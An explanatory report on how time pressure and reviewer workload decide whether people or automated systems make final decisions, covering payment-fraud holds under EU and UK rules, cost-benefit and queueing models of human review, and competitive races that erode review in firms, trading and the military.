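# Time Pressure and Who Makes the Final Decision: People or Automated Systems

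## What counts as a final decision and where people can take part in it

Automated systems approve payments, sort job seekers, remove posts and recommend medical treatments. Many organisations that run such systems have a person supervise them, a practice usually called human oversight. Software can assess a case in a fraction of a second, while a person needs time to notice it, read it, reach a view and act. Whether the person overseeing the system still has the last word depends on how the organisation has arranged the decision, and above all on which choice is final. A final decision is the choice after which an action takes effect unless someone later undoes it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats the moments just before that point as critical because an operator can still step in before anyone comes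 to harm.

### One payment under four arrangements

Suppose a bank customer orders a transfer of €4,000 to an account she has never paid before. The bank's fraud software compares the order with her past payments and rates it suspicious. A fraud analyst is on duty. The bank can arrange what happens next in four ways.

Under prior approval, the analyst makes the final decision, and the money stays where it is unless the analyst says yes. An analyst in this role is commonly called a "human in the loop", which *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines as a person who takes part in a particular algorithmic decision.

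Under a veto, the software releases the payment after, say, ten minutes unless the analyst stops it. An analyst who stops it has made the final decision. If the analyst is busy with another case or still undecided when the time runs out, the software's choice becomes final. People often call this arrangement a "human on the loop".

With advance limits, people decide beforehand what the software may do alone. For example, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation (Council of the EU, 2024) lets customers ask their bank for a ceiling on instant transfers, per day or per transaction. If a customer with a €1,000 ceiling orders a transfer of €4,000, the bank refuses the transfer and explains how to change the ceiling. Within the ceiling, the software makes the final decision on each payment. The customer decided about a whole class of payments, perhaps months earlier, and her silence has no effect because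 nobody asks her anything.

After-the-fact review also leaves the final decision to the software. The payment goes out, an analyst or a complaints team looks at the case later, and if nobody looks, the payment stands. The value of the review depends on whether anyone can still undo the action, which is often doubtful with payments. The April compromise text of the EU's draft Payment Services Regulation (Council of the EU, 2026) notes that fast automated systems make orders expensive to revoke after a certain point, and it classes a later refund to the payer as a new payment. A refund can therefore reimburse the customer while the thief keeps the original sum. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), banks would have to refund victims of fake bank calls within 15 business days, with conditions.

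That regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The Portugal Brief gives 14 December as the date of the final vote.

### When nobody answers

The default on silence is what the system does if the person has not answered when time runs out. It can matter more than the formal right to decide. An analyst can formally approve or refuse any payment under both prior approval and a veto, and an analyst who answers every case in time produces the same outcomes under both. The outcomes differ only when the analyst does not answer in time, because the payment is then held under prior approval but goes through under a veto.

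Suppose 1,000 suspicious payments arrive in a day and analysts have time to review 200. The analysts decide those 200 whether payments need prior approval or go out unless vetoed. The other 800 are all held under prior approval and all sent under a veto, so whoever chose the default decided the outcome of four times as many payments as the analysts did.

Neither default is safe in general. Wrongly releasing a payment may give money to a thief, and wrongly stopping one may make the customer lose a flat she was about to rent. Which default does less harm depends on how harmful a delay is and how often the software is wrong.

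Payment rules differ on what happens when a reply does not arrive. Under the Instant Payments Regulation, if the computer at the payee's bank does not confirm a transfer within ten seconds, the payer's bank must restore the payer's account as if the transfer had never happened. Under the draft Payment Services Regulation, a bank with objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud must suspend the transfer, try to reach the payer and then decide whether to let it through. For an ordinary transfer, it has until the end of the next business day. If the payer has not replied by then, the bank decides from its transaction monitoring and any other relevant information it holds. This evidence may be little more than the monitoring that raised the alarm.

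Liability encourages the bank to stop payments. Under the same draft, a bank that has such reasons and fails to suspend the transfer cannot make an honest customer bear the loss, and the bank has the burden of proof. However, the bank may not treat an order as suspect merely because it is unusual.

A person may answer in time without having really made the decision. The EDPS uses the term "quasi-automation", from a 2019 paper by Ben Wagner, for decisions that people formally make under the influence of a system's recommendations. If an operator accepts a result mainly because a machine produced it, the process is effectively automated. The briefing's example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the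 rating. The EDPS wants organisations to presume that a decision is automated wherever people rely this heavily on recommendations.

That is a sensible precaution, but frequent agreement is weak evidence of deference, because officers who studied every file would also often agree with an accurate tool. Cases where the advice was wrong are more informative because they show automation reliance, which is how far a person follows the machine's advice whether or not it is right.

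### Too little time, or too many cases

Time available is how long a decision can wait before the harm occurs or the chance is lost. Time required is how long a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act. This depends as much on the question as on the person. To use an example from the EDPS, a person can confirm in a moment that a photograph shows someone driving, but needs longer to judge whether it shows a traffic offence.

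Deadline pressure exists when the time available for a decision is shorter than, or close to, the time required. For example, an instant transfer in euro must reach the payee's account within ten seconds of the order, which is too little time for an analyst to open a file and telephone the customer. The Council of the EU draft therefore exempts instant transfers from the duty to notify and contact the payer. The bank must assess the payment using its monitoring and any other information it has, and must send any refusal within the same ten seconds. Formally the bank decides, but in practice its software does, within rules that its staff wrote earlier. The draft permits a purely automated refusal only with safeguards for the customer's rights.

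Legislators set that ten-second deadline, and they can also lengthen deadlines. Since 30 October 2024, HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* have allowed banks in the United Kingdom to delay certain sterling payments. The bank has until the end of the business day after the order arrives to establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It may then delay the payment only for as long as it needs to contact the customer or others who can help, and at most until the end of the fourth business day. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it, unless another law forbids that.

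This is a hold, a reversible step that gives a person time to decide. The customer can recover from the bank any charges and interest that the delay causes, whether or not the payment goes through. The regulations do not set an outcome for a customer who never replies, so on the fourth day the bank must make or refuse the payment based on what it knows.

A different problem, volume pressure, occurs when decisions arrive faster than reviewers can examine them, even if each could wait. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each received. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, excessive workloads were among the reasons they could not supervise it meaningfully. The advisers also lacked training and clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged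 or prohibited overrides, so the case does not isolate the effect of workload.

Volume pressure and deadline pressure also have different remedies. More staff relieve volume pressure but can't make a telephone call fit into a ten-second deadline. Holding suspicious payments relieves deadline pressure, but if they keep arriving faster than analysts clear them, the held payments pile up until the holds expire. The two kinds of pressure can feel identical to a reviewer. For example, content moderators often have seconds to judge a post that software has flagged. Many of those posts could wait another minute, and the time limit then comes from the length of the queue and the number of moderators.

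### Dividing the work between people and machines

The idea of dividing tasks according to what people and machines each do well goes back to 1951, when the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. The report listed abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day, such as improvising and exercising judgment, and abilities in which machines surpassed people, such as responding quickly and repeating routine work.

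In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978) described the division of work between people and computers on a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, a person does the whole job, and at the highest, the computer decides and acts alone. At level five, the computer acts if the person approves (prior approval). At level six, it chooses an action and gives the person time to stop it (a veto).

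Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, described the sixth level as giving a person a restricted time to veto. They also split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. In the fraud team, software might acquire and analyse all the information while the analyst selects the action. The analyst would then make the final decision but see only what the software had picked out.

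Crootof and colleagues criticize how policymakers have used this tradition. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the formula "men are better at, machines are better at", in which policymakers add a person to do what an algorithm does badly without asking how the two will work together. The combination is most likely to fail because of speed. The person is slower than the software, and the software can leave no time for the judgment the person was added to provide. The three disagree about how good people and algorithms are at deciding, but they agree that regulators should address the whole system, since a rule that merely puts a person in it can set that person up to fail.

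### Judgments that come too early

In the cases so far, the person has been too slow or too busy. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) adds a difficulty that even a faster person would face. It separates four aspects of algorithmic speed: duration (how long the system takes to reach a judgment), timing (whether it steps in before or after the conduct it judges), frequency (how often it judges), and lived time (how people experience all this).

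The argument about duration concerns information that does not exist yet. Susser imagines a post that reads like a death threat until later posts show that the recipient is a friend who had lured the writer to a surprise party. That context was not available anywhere when the post appeared, so a careful human moderator would have lacked it just as the software did. Having a person make a premature judgment therefore does not fix it. Deleting the post may even end the conversation that would have explained it.

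Waiting can do harm, because some threats are real and stay visible in the meantime. Susser also grants that waiting may not help, since friends may never spell out a joke they both understand. Susser's examples show that early judgments can fail because information is missing, but not how many do. They also explain why a hold is more useful than extra thinking time, because the telephone call to the customer can produce a fact that nobody at the bank had.

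Susser points out that prevention used to rest on decisions people made in advance, such as installing a lock and choosing who got a key. Fast software lets institutions prevent things that call for judgment on the spot. One of Susser's examples is banks halting suspicious payments. As decision times approach zero, prevention may become the normal method without anyone choosing it.

Making judgments more often changes some kinds of judgment more than others. More frequent checks make a speed camera more precise, but credit scores that change constantly, rather than roughly monthly as they once did, give borrowers less chance to make up for a misstep before it counts against them. Susser is more tentative about how people experience time, and suggests that they need time to understand a decision before they can accept or contest it.

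Speeding up decisions can also move review to a later stage, which Susser calls displacement. Social media companies automated much of their moderation and accepted the errors. Users then demanded a right to contest decisions, and the companies had to build slow appeals processes. Susser also cites a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* investigation which found that Facebook gave politicians and celebrities an extra layer of human review before it removed their posts, while ordinary users went through the faster system.

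Three questions need evidence. Does speed itself determine whether a person or an automated system makes the final decision, or does that depend mainly on staffing, training and managers' instructions? When software acts before people can, does oversight shift to limits that people set in advance or to appeals and refunds afterwards? What is the net cost of keeping a person at the point of decision, counting delay, wages and the errors that review prevents?

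## Theory: when waiting for a person costs more than it saves

A bank that has an analyst approve suspicious payments pays her wages and keeps customers waiting, and in return it makes fewer mistakes. Review pays when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of the reviewer's time plus the cost of the delay:

> (machine error rate − error rate after review) × loss per error > reviewer cost × review time + delay cost × (queue time + review time)

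Suppose that software decides wrongly in 2% of cases and that a human reviewer reduces this to 0.5%. Each mistake costs $1,000, and a review takes ten minutes at $1 a minute, with no queue. The review then prevents an average loss of $15 per case. Its total cost is $11 if each minute of delay costs $0.10, and $20 if each minute costs $1, so the review saves money only when delay costs less than $0.50 a minute.

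A queue has the same effect as a higher delay cost. Even when delay costs $0.10 a minute, the review costs more than it saves once a case waits more than 40 minutes before anyone opens it. Wang and Rachev point out in *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) that with a fixed team, each case sent for review also delays the cases behind it, so the cost of a review rises with the backlog.

All this assumes the person can answer in time. If queue time and review time together exceed the time available, prior approval is impossible. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, give the example of weapons that shoot down incoming missiles and mortar shells. Armed forces can set these weapons to fire without a human decision because there may be too little time for anyone to react.

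### Changing one number at a time

| Case | Losses prevented | Reviewer's time | Delay and hold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay costs $0.10 a minute | $15.00 | $10.00 | $1.00 | gains $4.00 |
| Delay costs $1 a minute | $15.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | loses $5.00 |
| Machine errs in 1% of cases, delay at $0.10 | $7.50 | $10.00 | $1.00 | loses $3.50 |
| A mistake costs $10,000, delay at $1 | $150.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 | gains $130.00 |
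| A $2 hold cuts the delay cost from $1 to $0.10 | $15.00 | $10.00 | $3.00 | gains $2.00 |
| Review after the action, 90% of the loss recoverable | $13.50 | $10.00 | none | gains $3.50 |

A more accurate machine makes review less worthwhile even when nobody is in a hurry. If the machine in the example made half as many mistakes and the reviewer still caught three quarters of them, she would prevent $7.50 of losses per case, which is less than the cost of her time.

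That catch rate is uncertain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) studies software that one system writes and another checks. It shows that two checks protect less than you would expect from their separate error rates if both fail on the same difficult cases. The same can happen with a human reviewer, because a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view no longer judges independently. If our reviewer missed 60% of the machine's mistakes rather than 25%, she would prevent only $8 of losses, and the review would not pay for itself even if the delay cost nothing.

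The average error rate also hides large differences between cases. Suppose that one payment in ten has a 15.5% chance of being wrongly decided and the rest have a 0.5% chance, which still averages 2%. Reviewing a risky payment prevents about $116 of losses, far more than the $20 cost, while reviewing one of the others prevents less than $4. A bank with a high delay cost can therefore keep its analyst for the risky payments and let the software decide the rest.

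*Act or Escalate?* (2026) works out when an AI agent should refer a decision to a person. In its model, the agent compares the cost of the person's labour with the expected cost of acting wrongly. If labour costs $10 and a mistake costs $1,000, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) adds the reviewer's own mistakes to the cost of asking, which raises the threshold to about 1.3% if the reviewer misses a quarter of the errors. The same paper proves that when an organisation sends the cases most worth reviewing first, each further case saves less than the one before.

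Both rules require an accurate estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong. *Act or Escalate?* shows that expected costs grow as the machine's confidence moves further above or below its true accuracy. The machine would send the analyst too few cases if it were overconfident and waste her time if it were underconfident.

Delay matters much less when errors are more expensive. If a mistake costs $10,000, human review saves money as long as waiting costs less than $14 a minute. A bank might therefore sensibly let software release a €40 card payment but have a person review a house purchase, even if both customers are equally impatient.

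The best time for review depends on whether the action can be reversed. If the bank can recover 90% of the loss by correcting a mistake afterwards, an analyst who checks the case after the payment has gone out still prevents $13.50 of losses without delaying the payment. With delay at $1 a minute, prior approval loses $5 per case, while later review gains $3.50, provided the analyst finds the mistake in time to correct it. If the action is irreversible, later review prevents no losses, so the bank must either review the case beforehand or not review it at all.

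Ghanem proposes five criteria for deciding how much a machine may do alone: consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability and adversarial exposure, meaning whether someone is trying to fool the system. The first three correspond closely to the numbers above. Adversarial exposure is harder to account for, because a thief who learns which payments escape review will send more of them, and the 2% error rate will no longer hold.

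### What a hold is worth

In the table, the bank pays $2 for a hold, which might cover a message to the customer and some goodwill. The hold lowers the delay cost from $1 to $0.10 a minute, which makes review worthwhile again. The bank should pay at most $4 for the hold, because that is how much review gains at the lower delay cost.

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) analysed waiting for a person's decision, using a system from their own office around 2000. Each researcher had a software assistant, named Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user for presentations. When it was unclear whether the user would make a meeting, Friday could ask, decide by itself, or postpone the meeting to give the user longer to reply.

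They found that postponing helps most when the chance of a reply is neither very low nor very high. A user who is unlikely to answer won't use the extra time, and one who is about to answer doesn't need it. Each further postponement also does more harm, since colleagues tolerate a first postponement better than a third. An early version of Friday didn't account for this and delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

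### Why a faster machine does not by itself remove the person

The machine's speed does not appear in the inequality. If fraud software that used to take a second now takes a millisecond, waiting ten minutes for the analyst does as much harm as before, and her review prevents the same losses. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, reach a similar conclusion about AI that drafts work for people to check. Faster drafts relieve an overloaded team only if people spend less time checking them and fixing the mistakes that slip through than they would spend doing the work by hand.

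Speed can still indirectly weaken the case for having a person decide. A faster machine may produce more cases and so lengthen the queue, or legislators may set a deadline that only machines can meet, as they did with the ten-second transfer.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models another case, in which agents keep working while a question waits for a person. A task is finished when both the agent's work and the person's answer are ready, so asking delays the task only if the answer arrives after the agent's work is done. If the answer takes 20 minutes, an agent with 30 minutes of other work loses no time by asking, but a faster agent that does the same work in 5 minutes has to wait another 15.

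Even so, the faster agent's task is done ten minutes sooner than the slower one's. Leaving the person out makes sense only if the 15 minutes of waiting do more harm than the mistakes her answer prevents, so the decision again depends on how much harm the delay does.

### Losses that jump at a deadline

The inequality assumes that each minute of delay adds the same loss, but many losses do not grow at a constant rate. A time-utility function describes how an action's value depends on when it is completed. E. Douglas Jensen, C. Douglas Locke and Hideyuki Tokuda introduced the idea in 1985 for computer systems that have to schedule urgent tasks. An ordinary deadline is one such function, in which the action has its full value until the deadline and none afterwards. Other actions lose value steadily or at an increasing rate.

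In *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, a 1991 paper that went online in 2013, Horvitz and Rutledge (2013) applied the approach to emergency medicine. To measure the harm of delay, they asked a decision-maker to imagine a treatment that would either cure an acute illness at once or kill painlessly, and to give the highest risk of death he would accept rather than wait for ordinary treatment at a given time. The later the ordinary treatment, the higher the acceptable risk, and the increase measures the harm of waiting. They expressed it in micromorts per second, where a micromort is a one-in-a-million chance of death.

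Their program, Protos, used these estimates of the harm from delay to decide how long to calculate before recommending a treatment. In one case, a patient might have had a life-threatening breathing problem that required dangerous ventilation therapy. Protos stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy. When Horvitz and Rutledge made delay less harmful in the same case, it continued for 40 seconds and made the same recommendation. The example concerns computing time, but the same principle applies to people. More thought is worthwhile until the harm from further delay exceeds the expected benefit of thinking longer. The figures came from expert judgment, with Rutledge himself as the emergency physician, so they illustrate the method better than they measure the actual harm from delay.

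When the loss from waiting comes all at once, the slowest reviews matter more than the average one. Suppose waiting costs nothing for 12 minutes, after which the organisation loses $500. If reviews always take ten minutes, each one gains the organisation $5. But if more than one review in a hundred runs past the deadline, the expected loss per review exceeds $5 and review no longer pays, even if the average review finishes well before the deadline.

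The result depends on what the machine does if the person does not answer. If it acts just before the deadline, a late review wastes $10 of her time but does not cause the $500 loss. Even if one review in ten came too late, this arrangement would gain $3.50 per case. A veto may therefore be worth its cost to an organisation even when requiring prior approval is not.

In the model by Scerri and colleagues, a machine that has asked a person to decide should take the decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the benefit of the person's better judgment. If each minute of delay does the same harm, and the person is as likely to answer in the next minute as in the last, this comparison never changes. A machine that was right to ask should then keep waiting indefinitely.

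Friday ran into trouble under both rules for handling a user's silence. At first it waited indefinitely for its user to answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had it act alone after five minutes, and one copy of Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Users took about five minutes to answer at their desks but about an hour on a handheld device, so a single time limit could not suit both. According to the model, the five-minute limit works well when the software decides about as well as the user, but badly when the user's decisions are ten times as valuable.

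### When the cost of waiting depends on a rival

In a competition, the harm from delay depends partly on how fast the other side decides. A lender may lose nothing by taking ten minutes for a review if its competitor takes as long, but it may lose the customer if the competitor answers immediately.

Suppose that review costs each of two firms $10 per case and prevents $15 of losses, for a net gain of $5. If only one firm keeps review, the other is faster and takes $8 of profit from it. The table gives firm A's result first.

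| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | $5, $5 | −$3, $8 |
| **A drops review** | $8, −$3 | $0, $0 |

A earns more by dropping review, whatever B does. If B keeps review, A earns $8 by dropping it and $5 by keeping it. If B drops review, A earns nothing by dropping it too and loses $3 by keeping it. B faces the same payoffs, so both drop review and earn nothing, although each would have earned $5 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

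In this example, competition leads the firms to drop review only when the reward for being faster is larger than the net value of the review. If the faster firm took only $3 from its rival, each firm would do better by keeping review, whatever the other did.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, describe a cable between New York and Chicago that cost an estimated $300 million and cut the round trip for messages from 16 milliseconds to 13. All the trading firms in their model would be better off if none invested in speed, but each gains by investing when the others do not. The model concerns spending on speed rather than human review, but they also observe that checking code for errors takes time, and that firms in the race gain by giving up some reliability for speed.

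*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes the same dilemma for AI developers and the countries behind them. Each side values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A side that slows down to make its systems safer falls behind, so both reduce safety work to the lowest level they can sustain. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, includes one in which a company executive must choose between phasing in automation with protections for workers and automating fully. If only the rival automates fully, it can undercut the executive's company on price and take its clients.

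These models and invented scenarios show how the pressure could work, but not how strong it is. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026), a comparative case study, provides some evidence from practice that links competitive pressure to shorter timelines for ethical governance. This link does not establish how much competition shortened them.

The military version of the argument is older. Altmann and Sauer expect speed to decide future contests between unmanned weapons, so they expect armed forces to stop waiting for human commands. They cite Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things faster than human reaction time, such as cyber warfare. Work added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to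 compete. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) reports that some Chinese scholars foresee a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions.

In each of these fields, the argument holds only if the faster side wins, its mistakes do it little harm, and the rivals cannot rely on an agreement to keep human review.

### Does speed win?

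Trading offers the best evidence that waiting for a person can cost more than it saves. Exchanges process orders one at a time, so when news changes a price, only the first order to arrive profits. Budish and colleagues studied a common opportunity, a brief gap between the prices of two securities that track the same share index. The gap typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 by 2011, both shorter than a blink, which takes about 400. The typical profit per unit traded hardly changed, so firms had to keep getting faster to earn the same profit.

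However, speed wins there because exchanges process orders continuously. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges process orders in batches, for example once a second. A lead of one millisecond would then be worth a thousandth as much as under continuous trading, and firms would compete on price. In the payoff table, any rule that cut the $8 reward to less than $5 would make keeping review the better choice for both firms.

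Military claims about speed often concern things other than individual decisions, such as how quickly to adopt AI. In its AI strategy, the US Department of War (2026) tells its leaders that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles. Faster adoption can shorten the review a system gets before anyone uses it, but the strategy sets no time limit for approving a strike, and an army could adopt AI quickly while still requiring that approval.

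In NTI's *Risky Business*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz warns that fighting at machine speed can bring a quicker victory but also a quicker defeat. How much a state needs speed depends on what happens if it waits. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that a nuclear power confident that it could retaliate after an attack has less reason to automate in dangerous ways. In this report's terms, forces that can survive an attack lower the delay cost, because their leaders lose less by taking time to check a warning. Horowitz acknowledges that it is too early to test his argument with evidence.

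### Who pays for the mistakes?

In the payoff table, each firm bears the full cost of its mistakes. If customers or bystanders bear half, review saves the firm only $7.50 and costs it $10. The firm would then drop review even without a rival, and the remedy would be holding the firm liable for the harm to others rather than an agreement between competitors.

Mistakes can also hurt the faster side. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomous weapons could attack their own side before anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces a reason to keep people involved in the decision.

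*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes an experimental game that helps show how serious mistakes must be before racing stops being attractive. In each round, two companies choose whether to develop safely or unsafely. A safe company advances one step and pays a cost. An unsafe company advances one and a half steps but increases its risk of a setback, which matters only if it is ahead at the end. The players don't know how many rounds the race will last, and the leader at the end wins a prize of 100.

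*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a race between two companies, each of which always develops safely or always develops unsafely. When the maximum risk of a setback is below about 51.5%, the only stable outcome is for both to develop unsafely. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, it is stable for both to develop safely or for both to develop unsafely, so a company's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Above 92.1%, the only stable outcome is for both to develop safely.

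At a risk of 30%, the expected payoffs rank in the same order as in the payoff table. An unsafe company with a safe rival expects about 85 points, two safe companies expect 59 each, two unsafe ones about 48 each, and a safe company with an unsafe rival about 5. Below a risk of roughly 13%, there is no dilemma, because two unsafe companies do better than two safe ones.

These thresholds are high mainly because the leader takes the whole prize. A real developer that comes second may still have a profitable product, which would give it less reason to take such risks. The game also leaves out harm to anyone other than the two companies.

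*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development under the threat of a disaster. When the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold back to keep pace with safety work, and both outcomes are stable. Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms all favour holding back. But even when safety work advances almost as fast as development, the firms may still race because each expects the other to.

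### Can rivals rely on an agreement?

When both outcomes are stable, a promise can be enough if each side believes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm gains by breaking its promise, so the firms also need some way to detect a breach and respond to it.

Detection is difficult for weapons. Altmann and Sauer contrast nuclear weapons, which require ores and centrifuges, with autonomous weapons, which use widely available parts and depend mainly on software. Inspectors could count drones without learning whether the software waits for a person. AI developers face a similar problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes a two-firm model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep holding back.

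According to Horowitz, four nuclear powers (the United States, China, France and Britain) have nevertheless pledged to keep AI out of the most important decisions about nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of these weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expresses doubt that these assurances settle the matter for every nuclear power.

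Nobody can fully verify these promises, but states have more reason to keep them than the firms in the payoff table do, because a nuclear war started by a false alarm would be a disaster for both sides, including the faster one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each nation might insist on its adversaries keeping human control. This makes sense if a nation's main fear is an enemy's mistake.

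Financial markets would not need this kind of trust, because an exchange that processed orders once a second would apply the rule to every trader. The obstacle is that many exchanges profit from the race for speed by selling fast traders privileged access, as *why is it hard for securities exchanges* (2019), a blog post on later work by Budish with Robin Lee and John Shim, explains. All 13 US stock exchanges still used continuous trading in early 2019.

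## Theory: how many decisions a team of reviewers can handle

Even when every case is worth reviewing, an organisation may not have enough people to review them all. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as V × L ≤ C. V is the number of cases that arrive in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. If a bank's software flags 10,000 payments a day and each takes five minutes to review, the bank needs about 833 hours of review a day. At six productive hours per person, that requires 139 people.

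L is hard to determine. Naito divides it into identifying the kind of statement, judging it, and responding, for example by writing a reasoned refusal. He expects more accurate software to shorten only the judging, largely because reviewers check less when they rarely find mistakes.

Suppose 2% of the 10,000 decisions are wrong and reviewers catch three quarters of the mistakes in the cases they review. When they review every case, they catch 150 mistakes and miss 50. If the volume doubles but the staff stays the same size, the team can review only half the cases at the same depth. It still catches 150 mistakes but now misses 250. A manager who counts only the mistakes that reviewers catch would see no change.

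### Why queues form before the team is full

A reviewer can have enough time on average and still keep cases waiting. Cases arrive in bursts, some take longer than others, and nobody can save up a quiet quarter of an hour for a busy one. For one reviewer with random arrivals and random review times, queueing theory gives the average wait before a review begins:

> mean wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of cases the reviewer can finish in an hour, λ is the number that arrive in an hour, and ρ = λ/μ is the share of the time she is busy. The table shows the result for a reviewer who can finish 12 cases an hour and takes them in order of arrival.

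| Arrivals per hour | Share of time busy | Mean wait | Cases that wait over an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 minutes | 0.1% |
| 9 | 75% | 15 minutes | 4% |
| 10.8 | 90% | 45 minutes | 27% |
| 11.4 | 95% | 95 minutes | 52% |
| 12 or more | 100% | grows without limit | eventually all |

When arrivals rise from 9 to 11.4 an hour, the reviewer's work increases by about a quarter, but the average wait becomes six times as long. Volume pressure can therefore create deadline pressure. If the bank can hold a payment for only an hour, a reviewer who needs five minutes per payment will be too late for more than half of them at 11.4 arrivals an hour.

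Large teams do much better if they share one queue. With 139 reviewers, each busy 95% of the time, the average wait is about 20 seconds, because somebody is nearly always about to finish. A team loses some of this advantage when it splits by specialty, language or shift.

Sharing a queue cannot help once cases arrive faster than the team can finish them. If 10,500 payments arrive each day and the team completes 10,000, the backlog reaches 10,000 after 20 working days. A new payment then waits one working day, because the wait equals the backlog divided by the number of payments completed per day.

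### Four ways to restore the balance

Suppose the number of flagged payments rises from 10,000 to 12,000 a day. The bank with 139 reviewers has four options.

| Remedy | What it takes | What the bank gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hire | 28 more reviewers | Their wages, and the time it takes to train them |
| Spend less time per case | 4 minutes 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | The mistakes that only a longer look would reveal |
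| Review a selection | About 10,000 of the 12,000 cases | A human decision on the other 2,000 |
| Slow the machine | A limit of 10,000 cases a day | Whatever the delayed or abandoned cases were worth |

Hiring more reviewers works if the workload rises only once. If it keeps growing by 30% a year, Naito calculates that doubling the staff postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, and even a permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones it by 11.4 years. To avoid overload, staff numbers would have to grow as fast as the workload. This argument applies where outsiders can use AI to produce more cases, as with court filings or papers for peer review. It applies much less to a hospital, because faster software does not multiply its caseload.

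Spending less time per case is the easiest remedy to adopt by accident, because reviewers who fall behind may speed up without anyone deciding they should. Naito cites research finding that patent examiners search less and grant more patents when they have fewer hours per application.

Organisations can plan ahead to slow an automated system so that reviewers have time to examine each case thoroughly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When the load exceeds this maximum, the organisation should slow the system, pause low-priority AI agents or add reviewers. The report also suggests planting known errors among the cases and measuring how many the reviewers catch, which would reveal a decline in attention that doesn't show up in approval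 counts.

Naito proposes a cap on review time, such as 100 hours a week, with unfinished work carried over. The cap keeps each review thorough, but if demand keeps growing, the institution must admit an ever smaller share of submissions or accept ever longer delays. Naito would therefore also make large and complex submissions more costly to file. In his simulation, this design postpones overload by a median of three years compared with adding review capacity alone. The growth rates are assumptions, and the advantage disappears in most runs if submitters learn to get around the design within about six years.

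### Choosing which cases people see

Selective review leaves some final decisions to the machine so that people can examine the rest properly. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) recommends devoting review time to the cases where it improves quality most, but these cases are hard to identify in advance.

A common method is a confidence threshold, which sends human reviewers only the cases where the software's confidence is low. Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening, where two radiologists traditionally read each mammogram. *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (Applied Radiology, 2025) describes a test on more than 41,000 past Dutch mammograms. Using only the software to read mammograms where its confidence was high cut the radiologists' workload by 38%, with similar rates of cancer detection and of women called back for further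 tests. One of the researchers told RSNA, the radiology society that published the study, "We're not there yet" when asked about sending women home without any radiologist having looked at their images.

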